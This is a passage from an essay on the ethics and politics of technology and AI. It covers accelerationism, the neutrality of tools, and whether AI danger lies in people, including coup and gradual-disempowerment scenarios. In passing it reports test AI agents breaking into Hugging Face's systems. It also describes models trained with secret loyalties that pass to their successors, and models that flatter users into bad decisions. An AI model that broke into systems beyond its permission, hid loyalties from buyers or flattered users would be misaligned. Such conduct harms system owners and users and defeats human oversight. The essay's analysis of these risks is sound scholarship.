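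Andreessen supported this with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. Restraint therefore seems to deprive society of large benefits. He wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that allowing those deaths is a form of murder. He attacked the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that uncertain but serious dangers justify holding back, and blamed it for the failure to build far more nuclear power stations.

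Much of the historical evidence supports Andreessen. Vaccines and higher crop yields have saved an enormous number of lives. The objection in VentureBeat was that technology creates new problems as it solves old ones, as the combustion engine contributed to climate change, and that many people lack access to the benefits. Andreessen's answer to at least the first point is that more technology can solve the new problems too. A stronger objection is that growth and restraint have usually come together. Vaccines go through safety trials, and airlines grew under strict inspection, so part of that growth happened under regulation.

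Nordhaus's figure also supports Andreessen's case less than he wanted. It is an average for past innovations and does not account for a rare invention that does immense damage. If makers receive only a small share of the benefits, they may also bear only a small share of the harms, unless the law makes them pay. That would lead them to invent too little and take too little care.

Whether a delay is worth its price depends on two quantities. Suppose it costs a fraction *d* of all future benefits, *V*, but cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe them all out from *p* to *p* − *r*. Going ahead is worth (1 − *p*)*V*, and waiting is worth (1 − *p* + *r*)(1 − *d*)*V*. Waiting is better when

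*r* > (1 − *p*)*d* / (1 − *d*).

If *p* is 10% and *d* is 1%, both invented figures, the delay has to reduce the risk by only about 0.9 percentage points. Andreessen's examples all concern *d*. He offered no estimate of *r*, and his conclusion follows easily only if *r* is close to zero. However, a person who cares mainly about people now alive should set *d* higher, because some of them will die during the delay.

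### Who defends technology whatever its results

These four writers mostly defend the freedom to build by pointing to what people gain from it, so their arguments would give them little reason to want a technology they were convinced would leave people worse off.

Flexner did hold a stronger view, but it was about knowledge. He wrote that the practical results of atomic physics were "not offered as a justification" for the physicists' work, and that a mathematical truth, like a symphony, needs no further defence. This justifies studying the atom but does not obviously justify building the bomb. Andreessen insisted that the machinery of markets and technology "serves us", which makes it a means to an end.

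Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes the people who come closest to valuing technology regardless of its results. One is the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single process that uses human beings and will eventually leave them behind. He did not see this as a reason to resist. Another is Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". In its founding notes from 2022, the movement describes a tendency in physics towards systems that capture more energy, urges people to go along with it, and disclaims any special loyalty to biological life. 404 Media pointed out that Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and echoed the movement's language. His manifesto, however, is much friendlier to human beings.

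A tendency can be real without being good, which is a problem for this stronger view. Epidemics tend to spread, but that is no reason to help them. Verdon and Land could answer that intelligence is valuable wherever it occurs, but that is a judgement about value, and others may ask why intelligence should outrank the lives of the people it displaces.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with guiding inventions. Early on, people can change an invention cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission from the early days of motoring that thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Decades later the traffic deaths and smog were obvious, but by then people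 had built whole suburbs around driving.

Both sides can cite Collingridge's dilemma in support because each stresses a different half of it. Thierer argues that society learns more by trial and error because nobody can plan for unknown effects. Jonas would reply that some errors cannot be corrected. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to reverse, for example by avoiding heavy dependence on one technology before anyone understands it.

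Thierer accepts precaution as a last resort, for instance when the alleged harm is highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He and Jonas could therefore agree about an invention that would certainly end civilisation. They disagree about what to do when such an outcome is possible but nobody can say how likely it is, which is roughly the situation with advanced AI.

### Changing the order

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a compromise that later writers call differential technology development. It focuses on which technology should come first rather than whether to have progress. Developers and funders try to speed up technologies that protect people and, where they can, delay the ones that create the danger until the protection is ready.

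Machines that print DNA show why it matters which of two technologies arrives first, even when both will arrive. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA check each order against the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, but a cheap benchtop machine would let a buyer avoid that check. If engineers build reliable screening into the machines before they become common, biologists get nearly all the benefit with less risk. If the machines spread first, thousands of unscreened ones will remain in use after somebody perfects the screening.

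This avoids some of Polanyi's objection, because the danger from a printed virus is already clear and nobody has to predict where basic science will lead. It works less well when the same work is both protective and dangerous. Training a language model to follow instructions makes it easier to control, but also makes it a better product, which attracts more investment in larger models. Delay is harder still, since a company that holds back may lose its place to one that doesn't.

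Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, took up the idea in a 2023 essay that was partly a response to Andreessen. He called his version "d/acc", where the *d* stands mainly for defence. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thought people should choose the direction of progress as well as its speed.

### The accelerationist reply in 2026

Even before the incidents of summer 2026, Andreessen's colleague Torenberg (2026) had conceded that there is "no iron law of the universe" that makes every invention good for humanity. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, which a16z published in March during a dispute over the US military's access to Anthropic's AI, imagines a private company that owns the atomic bomb in 1945 and will let President Truman use it only on the company's conditions. Torenberg nonetheless thought the only choice left was whom to trust with such weapons, not whether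 to build them. His view is closer to Ellul's than to the manifesto's, except that Torenberg still expected it to matter who was in charge.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Andreessen and the founders of e/acc do not seem to have published a detailed answer by early October, so the closest responses come from others who opposed or doubted the call. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. There is some basis for this suspicion, because Amodei had asked for exemptions from antitrust law so that AI companies could coordinate. But Amodei could be right about the danger even if he is self-interested, and the break-in happened regardless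 of his motives.

Other opponents feared losing a technological and economic lead, as reported in *Bunt w Dolinie Krzemowej. Twórcy AI chcą hamować wyścig, Trump wciska gaz*, a survey of Silicon Valley opinion in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. That worry would weaken if rivals slowed down too, but this looked unlikely in mid-September, when China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

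Biilmann (2026), who runs the software company Netlify, made a more careful case in *Natural pacing through human accountability*. He accepted that the warnings came from genuine fear and were not a ploy. But he objected to people talking as if AI might do harm without human involvement, since researchers had run the July tests without strong enough controls. He argued that if the law holds companies accountable for such harm, they will slow down where they need to, and nobody has to set a pace for the whole industry.

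Biilmann's proposal is trial and error in which companies pay for the damage they cause, and it depends on smaller accidents coming before any very large one. He thought a sudden jump from safety to extermination was the least likely part of the warnings. The Hugging Face break-in fits his expectation, since it caused alarm without a catastrophe. But a company can pay only for damage that it and its victims survive, so the threat of a lawsuit has to prevent the worst outcomes before they happen.

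## Whether a tool is neutral or carries its designer's values

Biilmann wanted companies to answer for the damage their AI does. Many engineers would add that the AI itself is never good or bad. This is the *neutrality thesis*, the claim that artefacts (things people make for a purpose, such as a bridge, a gun or a program) carry no moral values, and that only their uses can be good or bad. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes a version attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that a hammer doesn't care whether someone uses it to build a house or crush a skull. The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" makes the same point. Pope Leo denies the thesis in his encyclical.

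The thesis that tools are neutral matters to anyone who thinks AI safety should begin with designers' values. If it is true, those values never get into the product, and it makes more sense to watch the users.

### Pitt's argument

Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis. Joseph Pitt is unusual in having defended it at length, in a 2014 paper that takes its title from the gun slogan. His main argument has two premises:

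1. If an artefact had values in it, people could identify them empirically by examining the artefact.
2. Nobody can identify values empirically in an artefact.

Therefore artefacts have no values in them.

Pitt's example was a set of low bridges on Long Island, New York. The planner Robert Moses supposedly made them low to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who relied on them. Pitt was willing to suppose that Moses had racist intentions, but he wanted to know where in the bridges the racism was. He could see bricks, stones and pavement, but of the values he asked, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" Nor did he accept that the bridge's height, as given on the blueprint, could be the value. A blueprint has many figures, including one for the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt saw no principled way to say that one of them is a value and the rest are measurements.

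He defined a value as a person's or group's endorsement of "a preferred state of affairs" that motivates their actions. On this definition, the racism was a fact about Moses and did not become a property of the concrete the builders poured.

As a fallback, Pitt argued that even if values could get into artefacts, there would be too many of them for the claim to mean much. The president of his university may value its football stadium for the prestige it brings, a player may see it as a step towards a professional career, and a critic may think it has no place in an educational institution. Picking one of these as the stadium's value would be arbitrary, and saying that the stadium is full of values would be trivial, since every human decision involves them. Costa and Andrade (2024) note in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* that Pitt said he was defending this weaker position more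 seriously than the claim that artefacts have no values at all.

### Miller's objections and Heyndels's replies

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argued against both premises. Heyndels agreed that the argument fails but thought most of Miller's reasons were wrong.

Miller and Heyndels come closest to agreeing about Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement. Miller objected that a bridge cannot endorse anything, so the definition rules out its having values before anyone examines it. He preferred to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Heyndels also rejected Pitt's definition, because a value such as fairness is something people endorse, not their act of endorsing it. But he pointed out that this flaw counts against the second premise, whereas Miller had used it against the first.

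Miller's other objection to the first premise was that a value might be present without anyone being able to detect it. He imagined a blind woman who admires excellence in archery and collects mementoes of great archers, but cannot recognise a good archer when she meets one. Heyndels replied that sight is only one way of finding things out. The woman might notice how steadily the archer draws the bow, or how the archer talks about the sport. He added that "identifiable" has to mean identifiable by somebody suitably placed. A programmer might learn from X's source code whether the platform promotes its owner's posts, even though someone who can't program never will.

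Miller also observed that values in technology work best when people overlook them. Few passers-by realise that the bars between the seats on a city bench stop homeless people from lying down. That is a good observation, but as Heyndels says, a value that people overlook is still one they could find. To refute the first premise, Miller would need a value that nobody could ever find. (Heyndels didn't endorse the premise himself. He thought Pitt had left it too vague to assess.)

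Miller disputed the second premise, arguing that people can sometimes read values directly from an artefact or its plans. The design documents for one computer game for teaching girls to program listed autonomy and gender equity as aims. A road sign reading "danger" expresses concern for safety, partly through its shape and reflective surface. Heyndels thought a defender of neutrality could accept all this and still insist that the metal itself carries no values, because the sign has a message only for people who read it.

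Miller's most useful proposal was a test for when an artefact embodies a moral value. It does so if its function involves that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The test works for a bench with spikes. Bars between seats are harder to judge, since they also give elderly people something to push against when standing up. Miller offered the test only as a sufficient condition, so it doesn't settle mixed cases like this one, which include a great many designs.

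### What a function adds

Heyndels began by pointing out that Pitt's description of the bridge leaves out its function. A physicist could record the mass, shape and position of every part of a hammer without mentioning that its loose head makes it a bad hammer. The laws of physics apply equally to broken and sound hammers, so we have to know what a hammer is for to call it broken. An artefact is therefore a physical object with a function, which somebody normally intended, and anyone who looks for values among bricks and pavement has ignored that function from the start.

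He then drew two distinctions. One separates functions that explain why a thing exists, or why people go on making it, from functions that describe what it contributes to some larger system. A heart pumps blood, and this explains why animals have hearts. A water bottle on a desk may contribute in a tiny way to the economy, but that doesn't explain why the bottle is there. The other distinction separates functions that somebody intended from those that nobody did. Together they give four types. Heyndels used a bench with spikes as one of his examples, and with some invented details a bench can illustrate all four:

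| | Somebody intended it | Nobody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| **Explains why the bench exists** | The city ordered spikes to stop homeless people from sleeping on it. | The city chose a bench with a ridged seat for its looks. It keeps reordering that model because residents complain about it less, and no official has realised that this is because nobody can sleep on it. |
| **Describes what the bench does in a larger system** | Along with patrols and locked toilets, the bench keeps homeless people out of the centre, as the city planned. | By driving people from the centre, the bench also takes them away from a clinic there, which nobody had considered. |

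The types can overlap. The city's purpose in ordering spikes, for example, both explains the bench and describes its part in the wider policy.

Users' intentions can also be relevant. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but Heyndels thinks its use for killing helps explain why people kept making it. He concludes that an artefact's values can change if most people come to use it for a purpose that differs morally from the original one.

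People can discover all these functions by ordinary research. A historian can read a city's minutes and letters to learn why it ordered the spikes. An anthropologist may find that a totem pole holds a tribe together, although its members never thought of it that way. Testers can show that a camera follows some faces better than others. In 2009, two people did this with a video of a Hewlett-Packard camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

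Heyndels finally moved from functions to values, arguing that an artefact embodies a bad value if its makers intended a bad function and most people use it for that function. He also argued that an artefact goes against the value of fairness if it has a function that nobody intended but that adds to an unjust inequality, as the camera's fault may have done.

This step requires more than research, because a survey can show that spikes keep homeless people off a bench but not that this is cruel. A shopkeeper might say that the spikes keep seats free for tired customers. Pitt could therefore accept everything the historians and testers find and still say that the moral verdict comes from us and not from the bench. But he would then have conceded that the spiked bench's design makes it differ from an ordinary bench in a way that matters morally, and it is hard to see what practical point there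 would be in calling both neutral. Costa and Andrade take nearly this position, arguing that people can judge an artefact by its purpose and design without settling whether values are literally inside it.

Costa and Andrade also use functions to answer Pitt's stadium example. They argue that people's many reasons for building or liking a thing do not define it. A chair thrown in a fight is still for sitting on. This argument is convincing for chairs but less so for artefacts with several official purposes, or with a purpose as broad as "answer whatever the user asks".

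Miller answered the charge of triviality by pointing out how long artefacts last. The effects of a policy built into a structure continue after the people who made it are dead, whereas a council can repeal an ordinary policy in an afternoon. His example was the New York subway. Its designers could have made it accessible to disabled people from the start, but he thought the city would now have to dig up much of it to do so.

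### Winner and the Long Island bridges

The story about Moses comes from Langdon Winner, who in 1980 distinguished two ways in which artefacts can be political.

In the first, people settle a question about how a community will live by choosing a particular design. Winner wrote that Moses built about 200 low overpasses across the Long Island parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. The choice need not be malicious. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that, at more than $50,000, only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. As far as Winner knew, nobody had accused the inventors of plotting this.

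In the second, a technology requires a political arrangement, or at least strongly suits one, however its makers design the details. Winner's clearest case was the atomic bomb, which any state, democratic or not, has to keep under a strict chain of command. A weaker case is solar power, whose advocates said it suits local control without requiring it. A better design can fix a low bridge, but if a technology requires a hierarchy, anyone who dislikes the hierarchy has to do without the technology.

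Bernward Joerges, and separately Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, disputed the history behind the bridge story in 1999. Winner had relied on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and according to Heyndels, Joerges questioned Caro's evidence. Motive is hard to prove. If a rule already kept buses off the parkways, or if low bridges were cheaper, the height of the bridges would be weak evidence of what Moses wanted.

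The argument against neutrality does not depend on the Moses example. Pitt claimed that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and Heyndels points out that one possible counterexample refutes such a claim. A planner could build a bridge to keep people out, whether or not Moses did. There are also real cases in which the purpose is not in doubt. Miller describes the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces had extra chambers to speed up the work and no means of keeping one person's ashes apart from another's. The dispute over Moses does matter for judging how often designers deliberately build their prejudices into things, because a famous example that may be false is poor evidence that they do it often.

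### The gun slogan

The slogan is true in the sense that a gun does not pick a victim. Andrew Feenberg, another philosopher of technology, argued in his essay *On Guns and other Devices* that this is a very narrow view of guns. In feudal Japan, members of the upper class trained from childhood to kill with a sword, and their skill upheld their rule. But an untrained person with a gun could kill a samurai. Feenberg suggests that this is why the Tokugawa government collected the guns and took control of the gunmakers.

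The example shows that a gun has political effects because it is easy to use, but not that gunmakers held democratic values, and presumably most didn't. Feenberg treats effects and design separately, and he uses household examples to show values in design. American refrigerators are large because they suit families who drive to the shops, and manufacturers had to change the gas inside refrigerators after an international treaty to protect the ozone layer.

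Some philosophers make the bolder claim that a gun changes the person who holds it. Peter-Paul Verbeek wrote that it turns its holder into a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. But he also quotes Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and felt like a superhero when he carried a gun as a teenager. Canada knew that if he kept carrying it, he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Both reports are probably accurate, which suggests that the effect depends on the holder and the neighbourhood as well as the gun.

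### A language model compared with a hammer

A hammer works equally well for driving a nail and for hitting a person. A language model that developers have trained to refuse certain requests responds according to what the user seems to want its output for. It will help a user write a birthday poem but decline to help the same user make a poison. Some other tools also restrict how they are used, such as a car with a breath-test lock that won't start for a drunk driver. But the lock makes only one distinction, while a language model makes a vast number, many on subjects where reasonable people disagree.

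Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes define an artefact as embodying a value if its designers made it for the sake of that value and if, because of that design, using it tends to promote the value. Costa and Andrade defend a version of this definition. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. Van de Poel later extended the account to AI, distinguishing the value a system embodies from the value its designers intended, which they may have failed to build in, and from the value people realise by using it. A fatal crash does not by itself prove that a self-driving car embodies danger, because the circumstances may have been exceptional.

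Suppose a developer writes in its model specification that the model should not help anyone make a poison, and trains it to follow this rule. Before this training the model refused 10 of 100 test requests, and afterwards it refuses 98 (these figures are invented). If refusing does make people safer, the model meets van de Poel's definition. Pitt could still ask where the value is, and nobody could point to a single number, among the model's billions, that contains it. But the developer can find the disposition by experiment, and can check that the training caused it by comparing the two versions. Historians can do much less in the case of Moses. Miller's definition of a value also fits unusually well, because developers train these models with scores that rank some answers above others.

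The experiment shows a disposition, though, and different values can produce the same disposition. The company may have wanted to protect potential victims, or it may have wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. To find out which, someone would have to read the company's records or question its staff, much as with the bridges.

Recommendations are harder to reconcile with neutrality than refusals. A man who asks a chatbot whether his mother should move into a care home will get an answer that puts some considerations first, perhaps her safety or her independence, and leaves others out. Even a balanced answer depends on somebody's view of which options deserve a mention, while a refusal leaves him with whatever he already thought. A hammer doesn't favour one building over another, but researchers have measured political leanings in models' answers.

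A defender of neutrality could reply that most requests are not like this. The same model will correct the grammar of a condolence letter or a fraudulent invoice, and a deployer or user can change its behaviour substantially with a few instructions. For such work, it is fairly close to a neutral tool like a hammer. That seems right, and it suggests that neutrality comes in degrees and varies with the request. But Pitt's thesis still fails, because it says that artefacts never embody values.

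Opponents of neutrality disagree about whether a tool can embody values that nobody intended. Suppose human raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, so training produces a model that praises foolish business plans. Van de Poel requires intention, so on his account the model does not embody flattery as a value, and its designers have only failed to make it embody honesty. Heyndels counts unintended functions when they do certain kinds of harm, such as adding to social inequality, and someone could extend his reasoning to a model that regularly leads people to lose their savings. For safety, the broader view seems more useful, because the designers' good intentions do not reduce those people's losses. Van de Poel's stricter definition is better for judging whether designers achieved what they intended.

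This problem is likely to be larger for AI than for bridges. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that systems that learn are harder to control than older technology and more prone to unintended consequences. A system that keeps adapting after release may even lose values that its designers successfully built in. So a model can lack neutrality without carrying its designers' values. Anyone who concludes from AI's lack of neutrality that better designers will give us better AI also needs to show that training transmits what the designers intend.

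Winner's second kind of politics bears on Pope Leo's complaint that large companies often control the data and computing power. The cost of training the largest models may make this control unavoidable, as the atomic bomb makes a strict chain of command unavoidable. Or the cost may only make such control more likely. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, a much smaller organisation can run or modify the model, although somebody must first pay for the original training.

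### Who answers for a tool that isn't neutral

Pitt worried that people who find values in machines are looking for something other than themselves to blame. Miller replied that people can also avoid blame by calling technology neutral, as arms companies do when they say they merely supply tools. He also cited Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and later armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' blind devotion to their tasks. Speer thought the apparent moral neutrality of technology had left them without scruples about their work.

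Heyndels argues that the values in an artefact come from people, either from what they intended or from ignorance they should have corrected. If he is right, a designer can't disown a biased or dangerous design by saying it is only a tool. Designers of a product that many people will use have a particular duty to look for harm in advance, because they can change the design for everyone, which a single user usually can't do.

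None of this clears the user of blame. Costa and Andrade note that "the machine gun made me do it" would fail as a defence in court. Blaming one person more need not mean blaming another less. If a company releases a model that it knows will readily write messages to defraud pensioners, and a criminal uses it for that, the criminal is as guilty as if he had written the messages himself, and the company has also done something wrong.

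The neutrality thesis would not have excused the company either. A shopkeeper who sincerely believes that guns are neutral still does wrong if he sells one to a customer who has just said he is going to shoot his wife, because the shopkeeper knows what the customer plans to do. What users know matters too. A claims clerk who follows a model's recommendation, with no way of knowing that the model is biased against some customers, has a much better excuse than the fraudster. Her excuse is that she couldn't have known, and it would be just as good if the model were neutral and had broken down.

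## The case that the danger lies in the people who direct AI

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that could make itself more capable still. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

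Senior people at Anthropic backed Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. O'Connell (2026) wrote in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us all* that Amodei publicly agreed with Coxon's assessment.

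Over the next few weeks, several writers replied that the public should worry about the companies, not rogue machines. But Coxon had blamed the companies too. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he posted that many staff at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had grasped them but felt compelled to race in case someone less careful got there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble". Both sides thought the companies were behaving badly, but they disagreed about whether the machines could also become dangerous in their own right and whether saying so does any good.

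### The replies to Coxon

The Salon columnist complained that the industry talks about products when it is selling AI, but describes a force of nature with a will of its own when AI does damage. He thought executives could not take credit for the successes and disown the harms. He also borrowed the gun slogan from Republican rallies, but used it to accuse the makers, whom gun owners usually want to protect.

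The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, focused more on who gets to define the problem. He listed harms that are already visible and don't require a superhuman machine, including job losses, copied books and the power that society's infatuation with AI gives one industry. In his view, the industry has persuaded journalists that the people who build the technology must know best what it will do. He quoted Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who warned that writing rules for "a future fantasy" makes people "lose sight of where the real power lies".

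Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, went further and called people in the AI industry less reliable commentators than outsiders. Insiders do have a motive to exaggerate, since investors like powerful products. Coxon's financial motive looks weak, though, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). Employees have also seen systems and test results that outsiders have not. But Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting the fate of humanity.

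Nobody else seems to be good at forecasting either. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom The Irish Times interviewed for *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), compares two groups of forecasters. One gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, and the other a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction by the end of this century. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Véliz concludes that we can learn little about the world from these numbers. If so, they don't support confident reassurance either.

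Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks AI products can do a great deal of damage but considers extinction about as likely as an alien landing. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that AI companies are like toymakers who didn't realise a child could choke on a toy. When a child does choke, people ask how the company tested the toy, not what the toy wanted. Kaplan accused those responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of "incompetence and negligence", and of diverting attention from their own culpability.

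He also objected to the popular image of a thousand AI agents ganging up, because OpenAI had simply run one program many times in parallel on different problems. That correction is fair but not very reassuring, since a thousand copies of one program may well share the same fault, whereas a thousand people would probably include a few who refused to take part. The comparison with toys is also limited, because a toy stays on a high shelf, while companies sell AI agents for their ability to find another route when the first one fails.

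### Bad users and careless designers

People who say that humans are the danger mean different groups, such as users with bad aims, careless designers, or owners who want profit or power. Some mean incentives that nobody controls, and so do not blame anyone in particular.

The minister and former newspaper columnist Barbara Reynolds compared AI to a match, which can warm a house or burn it down. The comparison seems to place the danger with AI's users, and TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* makes a similar argument. It accepts that AI could contribute to human extinction through autonomous weapons or by making terrible weapons easier to design, but says that in both cases "the issue is humans".

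Bad users are surely part of the danger, but they can't explain all of it. Economist John Quiggin's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’ results in a website breach* (Crooked Timber, 2026) discusses a user who wanted only medical statistics but whose request to a chatbot set off a breach of a government website. Reynolds herself soon turned from the person using the technology to the corporations, and asked what values guide their decisions.

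Kaplan and the Salon columnist mostly accuse designers of carelessness. A careless designer can have excellent aims, so the remedy is more likely to be better testing, with penalties for skipping it, than a change in the designer's aims. That remedy works well when an industry knows what precautions to take, as toymakers know how to check for small parts. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they were prepared to launch training runs without fully understanding the systems that would result. If no available test would reveal a fault, a designer can take every known precaution and still release something dangerous, unless those precautions include not building it.

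### Owners who want profit

Many of the September critics mainly blamed the people in charge. Véliz said that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compared technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled with other people's money. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have argued from a longer span of history that new technology tends to enrich whoever controls it until others gain the power to insist on a share.

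Extinction would kill the executives too, so it is odd to suggest that they are knowingly sacrificing everyone's lives for profit. Véliz answers that some of them may overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them. The charge is more convincing for harms that fall on other people, such as lost jobs or stolen data, because an owner can fully understand those harms and still profit from them.

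### Owners who want power

A leader who wants power may be harder to stop than one who wants profit, because a fine or a lawsuit matters little to someone who expects to control the courts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask how a small group, such as the heads of an AI company or of a government, could use AI to seize a country. The core of their argument runs roughly as follows:

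1. Nobody rules alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to carry out orders.
2. Those people can refuse, leak the plan or do the job badly, and this limits what a leader can get away with. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, a coup collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs, including the fighting and the policing.
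4. A leader with such AI would no longer need their cooperation, so the check disappears unless somebody deliberately replaces it.

AI could make a plot easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people who have to know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people has about a 0.6% chance of staying secret (0.95¹⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and only five people have to know, the chance is about 77% (0.95⁵). Real conspirators watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a smaller group would still usually have fewer chances to fail.

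Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could give a small group this advantage. A head of state might openly insist that military AI obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone at an AI company might train a model with a secret loyalty that buyers, perhaps including the army, do not notice. (If AI systems later do most of the work of building their successors, that loyalty could pass from one generation to the next with few engineers able to spot it.) Or one group might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's, and use it to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons.

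In all three cases the AI may do exactly what its designers or owners intend, so the problem is not misalignment as safety researchers usually understand it. A model that refuses to help with any crime unless the chief executive orders it could be perfectly aligned with the chief executive, and making AI obedient would make the danger worse. The paper therefore recommends putting rules against helping with a coup in model specifications, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems. These measures are meant to work even when the person in charge has terrible values.

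How urgent this is depends on step 3. To make a coup easier, AI probably has to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal would stop the coup, though not every soldier and official. Armed forces have good reasons to keep people in those positions, and rival institutions may notice when a leader starts removing them. Still, a leader could introduce the machines over many years for ordinary reasons, like lower costs and fewer casualties, and only later discover that they also make a coup easier.

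### Incentives that nobody controls

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that doesn't require anyone to want a takeover. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, though far from perfectly. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The paper treats the systems' dependence on human labour and thought as the more important safeguard, and one that people easily overlook because they have never lived without it.

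In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. A person can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for nearly all work, most money will no longer go to workers. Firms will then have less reason to produce what people want and more reason to serve whoever still has money, which may increasingly mean other firms and their machines.

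Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states and culture. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has given even some autocrats a reason to build schools and extend rights. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens much less. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but this becomes less likely if machines can keep spreading it.

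As an early and fairly harmless example, the paper describes "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users who found it funny or alarming wrote about it, and their stories became training data for later models. People can now bring out something like Sydney in other companies' systems with a few lines of text.

Decision-makers who see the problem may be unable to act on it. A company that keeps people in charge of its purchasing will lose to a competitor whose AI buys faster and more cheaply, and the competitor can spend its profits on lobbying against rules that would slow it down. In the milder of two possible results that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but can no longer steer the economy. In the more extreme one, AI outbids people for land and energy, and they struggle to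 meet basic needs in a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

This resembles Ellul's view of technique, but the mechanism is easier to check. It predicts, for example, that governments become less responsive as they depend less on their citizens' work. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Several have used oil money to avoid bargaining with taxpayers, while Norway stayed a democracy. But Norway was already democratic when it found oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work, so it doesn't show what happens when citizens no longer do most of the work either.

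*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That seems a real weakness, because unemployed voters would have strong reasons to interrupt that progress and would still have votes for a good part of the process. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that wages may rise at first, so that the protest comes late, though neither side can say how late.

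Classing gradual loss of control as a danger that lies in people is somewhat misleading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as unintentional and as the work of many agents, and suggests managing it mostly through how society adopts AI and supports the people AI displaces. More conscientious designers would help only if they could also change the incentives.

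### The view that people will stay in control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the fullest argument that control will remain with people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

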